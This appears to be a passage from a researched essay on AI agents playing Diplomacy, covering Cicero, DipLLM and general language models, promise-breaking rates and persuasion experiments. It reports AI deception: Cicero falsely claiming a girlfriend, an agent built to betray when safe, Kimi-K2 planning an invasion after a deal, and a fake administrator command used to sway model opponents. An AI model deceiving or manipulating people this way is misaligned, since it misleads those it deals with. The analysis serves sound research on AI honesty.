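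The threat of punishment thus made the Learned Deviator keep nearly all its promises, though it has no built-in respect for them and is designed to betray its partners as soon as this is safe and profitable enough. Judging an agent's honesty by counting its broken promises can therefore be misleading. Cicero's low rate of broken commitments does not show what it would do if a betrayal were worth more.

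Punishment also hurts the player who carries it out, so agents that keep learning may stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate. Meta's league offered little of this incentive, because players couldn't see each other's usernames during a game. A player whom Cicero had betrayed could take revenge in that game, but wouldn't have recognised Cicero in the next one.

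### The opponents who were not told

League players also didn't know that one of their opponents was a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to test whether Cicero could pass as human and to measure its strength fairly, and they expected players who knew to be biased for or against cooperating with it. Their concern was reasonable, because a Diplomacy player whom nobody will work with does badly however skilled it is.

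As a compromise, the researchers could have told players that one of the seven was a program but not which one, as in the Diplodocus tournament. This would have given people fair warning, but it would also have encouraged them to look for signs of a machine in the messages, defeating much of the purpose of testing whether Cicero could pass as human.

The test depended on people believing that they were playing only against other people, and the researchers chose not to correct that belief. The website's general notice about AI research and the researchers' disclosure after the study make this choice easier to defend. But if deception is defined as requiring knowledge and a purpose, the choice comes closer to it than most of what Cicero wrote. The message about a girlfriend went further, because in it Cicero falsely claimed to have a human life when the player had only asked where it had been.

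The two sides disagree less about uses outside games. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could defraud people with dialogue controlled by a hidden plan. They name mandatory disclosure of bots in commercial and political settings as one safeguard, and call for more research before anyone deploys such systems. Park and colleagues want "bot-or-not" laws that would require companies to clearly distinguish AI systems and their output from human employees and their work.

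## Language models that play without a separate planner

A separate planner chose Cicero's orders, and the dialogue model only put them into words. Strong play may require this division of labour, or the planner may have made up for a language model too weak to find good moves by itself.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued for built-in structure in a November 2022 essay in Communications of the ACM. They pointed out that Cicero's designers had divided the work among specialised modules before any training began. Experts had also built some of the training data by hand, and one dataset was used to train the program not to miscount units. Cicero ties sentences to orders in a fixed notation, an approach Marcus and Davis consider neurosymbolic because it combines neural networks with explicit symbols. They concluded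 that machine learning may prove more valuable inside highly structured systems than on its own.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* argues instead that strategic reasoning emerges naturally from large-scale training of language models and needs no special training or architecture. If so, developers can drop hand-built parts such as Cicero's planner as general models improve. Cicero's success is not enough to determine whether this is true, because it does not show how well a stronger language model would have played in Cicero's place.

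### Moving the planner into the training data

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a general language model to play no-press Diplomacy without any search during the game. They started from Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Like DipNet, their agent chooses a turn's orders one unit at a time. Its input is a text description of the board, last turn's orders, the orders it has already chosen and the possible orders for the next unit. In one example, it plays Turkey and has ordered three of its four units. The fourth, a fleet in the Ionian Sea, has only six possible orders, such as moving to Greece or supporting another unit's move there.

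The model learned which order to choose from piKL, the planning algorithm that balances expected score against human habits. The target policy gives each complete action a a probability proportional to

exp( Q(a) + β · ln τ(a) ),

where Q(a) is the action's expected score against the other players' policies and τ(a) is its probability under DipNet, which serves as the human anchor. The number β plays the part of the anchor strength λ.

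This formula covers whole actions, so Xu and colleagues had to break it down into single orders. For each possible order, they sum the expression above over every way of completing the action, then choose an order with probability proportional to its sum. They prove that this gives the same probabilities for whole actions. Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 60% to France attacking Burgundy from Paris with support from Marseilles, 10% to attacking without support, and 30% to holding with both armies. The army in Paris should then attack with probability 70%. If it attacks, the army in Marseilles should support it with probability 6/7, so a supported attack has probability 70% × 6/7 = 60%.

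Computing all these sums would take too long, so the training gives every order the value of the complete action it came from. All the orders in one action then count equally. In effect, the language model imitates the planner's actions, with more weight on those the planner rated highly.

The planner is thus absent during play, but training relied heavily on it. DipNet played the training games, and piKL searched each position for 256 rounds over 50 candidate actions, using a value function from reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues put the amount of training data at 1.5% of what Cicero needed. They had to estimate Cicero's total from its use of graphics processors, because its developers had not published a number. The comparison also seems to leave out the human games used to train DipNet and the text on which Llama 3 had already been trained.

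A test against six copies of DipNet separates the effects of choosing orders one by one and of learning from the planner:

| How the model chooses orders | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All units at once | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| One unit at a time | 9.9% | 29.4% |

These are sum-of-squares scores, so an equal share among seven players is 14.3%. Llama 3 8B played very badly when it had to write a whole turn's orders at once, and training barely helped. Choosing one order at a time made the game manageable, but the model still needed the planner's examples to beat DipNet. The designers supplied both the order-by-order format and the planner's examples, which fits Marcus and Davis's view.

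### DipLLM against Cicero

DipLLM's average score was 23.0% in a pool of five no-press agents, none of which searched during play. Cicero's policy averaged 20.8%, and the other three agents scored below 7%. The standard errors are at most 0.3 points, so DipLLM's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But this version of Cicero had no conversations or planner. In the earlier tests by Cicero's developers, its self-play policy alone scored less than half as much as agents that searched.

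In a harder test, one DipLLM, still without search, played against six Ciceros that did search. According to Xu and colleagues, DipLLM won more than a seventh of the games at every amount of search they tried, and it used 10% to 20% of Cicero's time per turn. An 8-billion-parameter model can evidently learn much of what a planner finds. No people took part in these games. The players also exchanged no messages, so the results do not show that DipLLM would beat the full Cicero.

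Search still helped when the researchers gave it to DipLLM as well:

| DipLLM's rounds of search per turn | Score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The paper identifies the opponents in this experiment as Cicero in one place and DipNet in another. They were probably copies of Cicero, since DipLLM without search scored 29.4% against DipNet. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, but it suggests that even a model trained on a planner's choices benefits from planning during the game.

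In early 2025, general models without this training did far worse than DipLLM, a much smaller model that had learned from a Diplomacy planner. In another pool of no-press agents, DipLLM averaged 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o. The two models that write out their reasoning before answering, o3-mini and R1, scored about four times as much as GPT-4o, which is some evidence that general models can plan in words.

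### Playing from a description of the board

*Democratizing Diplomacy* tested general models in full-press games without training them on Diplomacy. The researchers built a harness, a program that describes the game to a language model, prompts it for messages and orders, and passes the answers to the game engine. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, the description includes the neighbouring territories, the nearest foreign units and supply centres, and the route to each. The harness also lists possible orders and keeps a record of the model's goals, relationships and private notes.

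Marcus and Davis observed that human players presumably have thoughts such as "If I threaten Germany then they may agree to support Holland", while Cicero succeeded without directly representing them. A general model can write such a thought in its notes and use it later. No value function or simulator checks the resulting plan, so its quality depends on the model.

In the standard test, the tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters. Games ended in 1925 at the latest, and each negotiation had three rounds of messages. The score is the sum of the year a player survived to, the number of supply centres it held then, and a bonus for winning early. Judging by the published numbers, the years appear to be counted from 1900, so a France that survives to 1925 with its three original centres gets 28 points.

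| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot AI) | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral AI) | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Stronger general models tended to do better. Across the twelve models tested, scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. The top six models scored too close together to rank. All the opponents were copies of one small language model, so these scores are not comparable with Cicero's 25.8% against people or with DipLLM's results.

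The models also made elementary mistakes. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of their orders, and many of the smaller models used more than half their orders to hold units in place. The researchers rewrote the instructions in three steps, ending with slogans such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE". With the new instructions, Mistral Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%, and Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three.

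So the models had some ability that the first instructions didn't bring out. But people had worked out that holding wasted turns and wrote this into the prompt, and the harness calculated the distances and most of the possible orders. A general model playing this way has no separate planner, but it still relies on structure built for Diplomacy.

Negotiation seemed to change which models did well. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages, but by only 0.65 in games with them. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to attack them. That is possible, but the margin of error on the smaller lead is wide enough that the true gap could be just as large with messages as without.

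### Games from 2026

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. A brief search of the 2026 literature found no games in which frontier models played against people or the full Cicero. It did find other results, but they are harder to interpret.

*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with COS-PLAY, an agent that builds a bank of reusable skills. In its example, GPT-5.4 stays at five supply centres for 13 consecutive phases. It attacks Sevastopol and the Ionian Sea at once, fails in both places and then loses Rumania. It keeps the same strategy, "Secure Balkan Frontier", for 14 of 15 steps. COS-PLAY grows from four centres to six, mostly by repeatedly using a fleet in Apulia to support one in the Ionian Sea. The example suggests that a much newer model can still spread its forces too thinly and fail to change a plan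 that isn't working, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

Other recent work is relevant to Cicero's inflexibility, which Marcus and Davis considered its greatest weakness. They expected that a new map or changed rules would require retraining Cicero almost from scratch, after people had played another 125,000 or so games to provide the data. They wrote that AlphaZero, by contrast, could learn Go on a larger board with little extra human work because it trains entirely through self-play.

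General language models can switch maps more easily than Cicero. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant set in China's Warring States period, which Cicero could not have played. The map has 46 territories and 27 supply centres, and a player needs 14 centres to win outright. Each copy has a persona based on historical and philosophical texts. Because all seven players are the same model, their results don't measure how well it plays.

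Real diplomacy would demand far more flexibility than playing on a new map. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that foreign policy has no limited set of positions or moves, and that states can even dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. States also pursue several goals at once, so there is no single score for a planner to maximise or a researcher to measure.

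### Promises between language models

A general-purpose language model writes its own messages and chooses its own orders, so no filter keeps the two consistent. *Democratizing Diplomacy* measured how often four models broke their promises, over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in the messages, and another compared them with the orders that followed. If the first copy found several promises, the researchers kept only the one it was most confident about. The opponents were again language models.

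| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out of a conflict | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defence, including non-aggression | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support for a unit or a position | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

On average, the models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. Cicero's rate of just under 1% is not comparable, because it is a share of all its messages to people, most of which contain no promise. The judge is also fairly unreliable. In a check of 50 messages, GPT-4o at three different settings agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

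The researchers infer from this pattern that the models take strategic disadvantage into account, since they keep the promises that restrict them least. But a lack of skill could produce much the same results. A model can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by ordering its units to hold, which many of these models did most of the time anyway. To keep a promise of support, it has to write an order that exactly matches another player's move, and the models often got such orders wrong. A count of broken promises therefore doesn't distinguish betrayal from a failed attempt to help.

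Individual games give better evidence of betrayal. In one, Kimi-K2 played France and told Italy to withdraw two armies or face war on several fronts. If Italy complied, France would move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, did everything France asked. Two game years later, France invaded. Kimi-K2 wrote in its private notes that the army in Tuscany was in position to threaten Italy, and planned to move it to Rome. The attack was clearly deliberate, although the notes do not show that Kimi-K2 was already planning it when it made the offer.

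After each negotiation, the harness prompts the model to record what it has agreed to and whether it intends to keep its word. If these notes reflect what drives the model's orders, they could help distinguish planned lies from changes of mind, which is difficult with Cicero's published messages. The reported rates were calculated without these notes.

In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Although Kimi-K2 could have defended itself, it gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, and o3 then moved against Ankara too. When o3 offered it an "honourable exit", Kimi-K2 agreed to disband its last unit and passed on information about Italy's plans. The researchers conclude that Kimi-K2 adapts to the strength of its opponents. But Kimi-K2 was winning in the first game and losing in the second, so its position on the board may explain the difference just as well.

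### Persuading models and persuading people

*Democratizing Diplomacy* also tested persuasion directly. The researchers set up a position in 1920 in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, then had various models play Turkey for one round of negotiation. Each model had to use a prescribed method, such as reasoned argument, a sincere apology or a lie. Mistral Small played all the other powers, and an attempt succeeded if it changed a relationship from "enemy" to anything better. The researchers ran 20 trials per method for each model playing Turkey.

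Lies and apologies worked better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 31% for a fake command from the administrator telling the recipient to obey Turkey. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1 mini almost never succeeded without the fake command.

These results depend at least as much on Mistral Small as on the persuaders. A human player would probably dismiss a message claiming to come from an administrator. Cicero's developers had a similar problem when their imitation agents rewarded whoever wrote the most messages. A model trained to persuade such opponents could get very good at exploiting them without becoming any more convincing to people.

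*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* used a language model to label human players' messages from about 4,000 webDiplomacy games for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, giving reasons and reassuring the other player. All eight were more common among players who gained supply centres that game year. Discussing moves had the highest correlation with gaining centres, at 0.24, followed by building rapport, at 0.20. Programs that used these labels to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline.

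The researchers then took 1,000 negotiations from the human games and had three language models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write the next reply. Magistral, the largest, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from it, especially in discussing moves and sharing information. All three were poor at reassurance and expressing personal thoughts. Training on 18,420 human messages from turns in which the sender was gaining centres made the models' tactics more like people's, most clearly in rapport, compliments and apologies.

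No model played a game in this study, and the link between tactics and success is only a correlation. Players who are doing well may write more because others want to work with them, and longer conversations contain more of every tactic. A model trained on the messages of successful players could learn to sound like them without learning when reassurance helps.

None of these experiments tests how well a current model would persuade human Diplomacy players. People adopted Cicero's suggestions about half as often as those of other people, but Cicero used a 2.7-billion-parameter language model from 2022. Outside the game, studies have found newer language models at least as persuasive as people.

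A Diplomacy player may be harder to persuade than most people, because they know that any player making a suggestion wants the same supply centres, and five others may be arguing for something else. Cicero's poor record at persuasion is no longer evidence that language models in general are weak persuaders.
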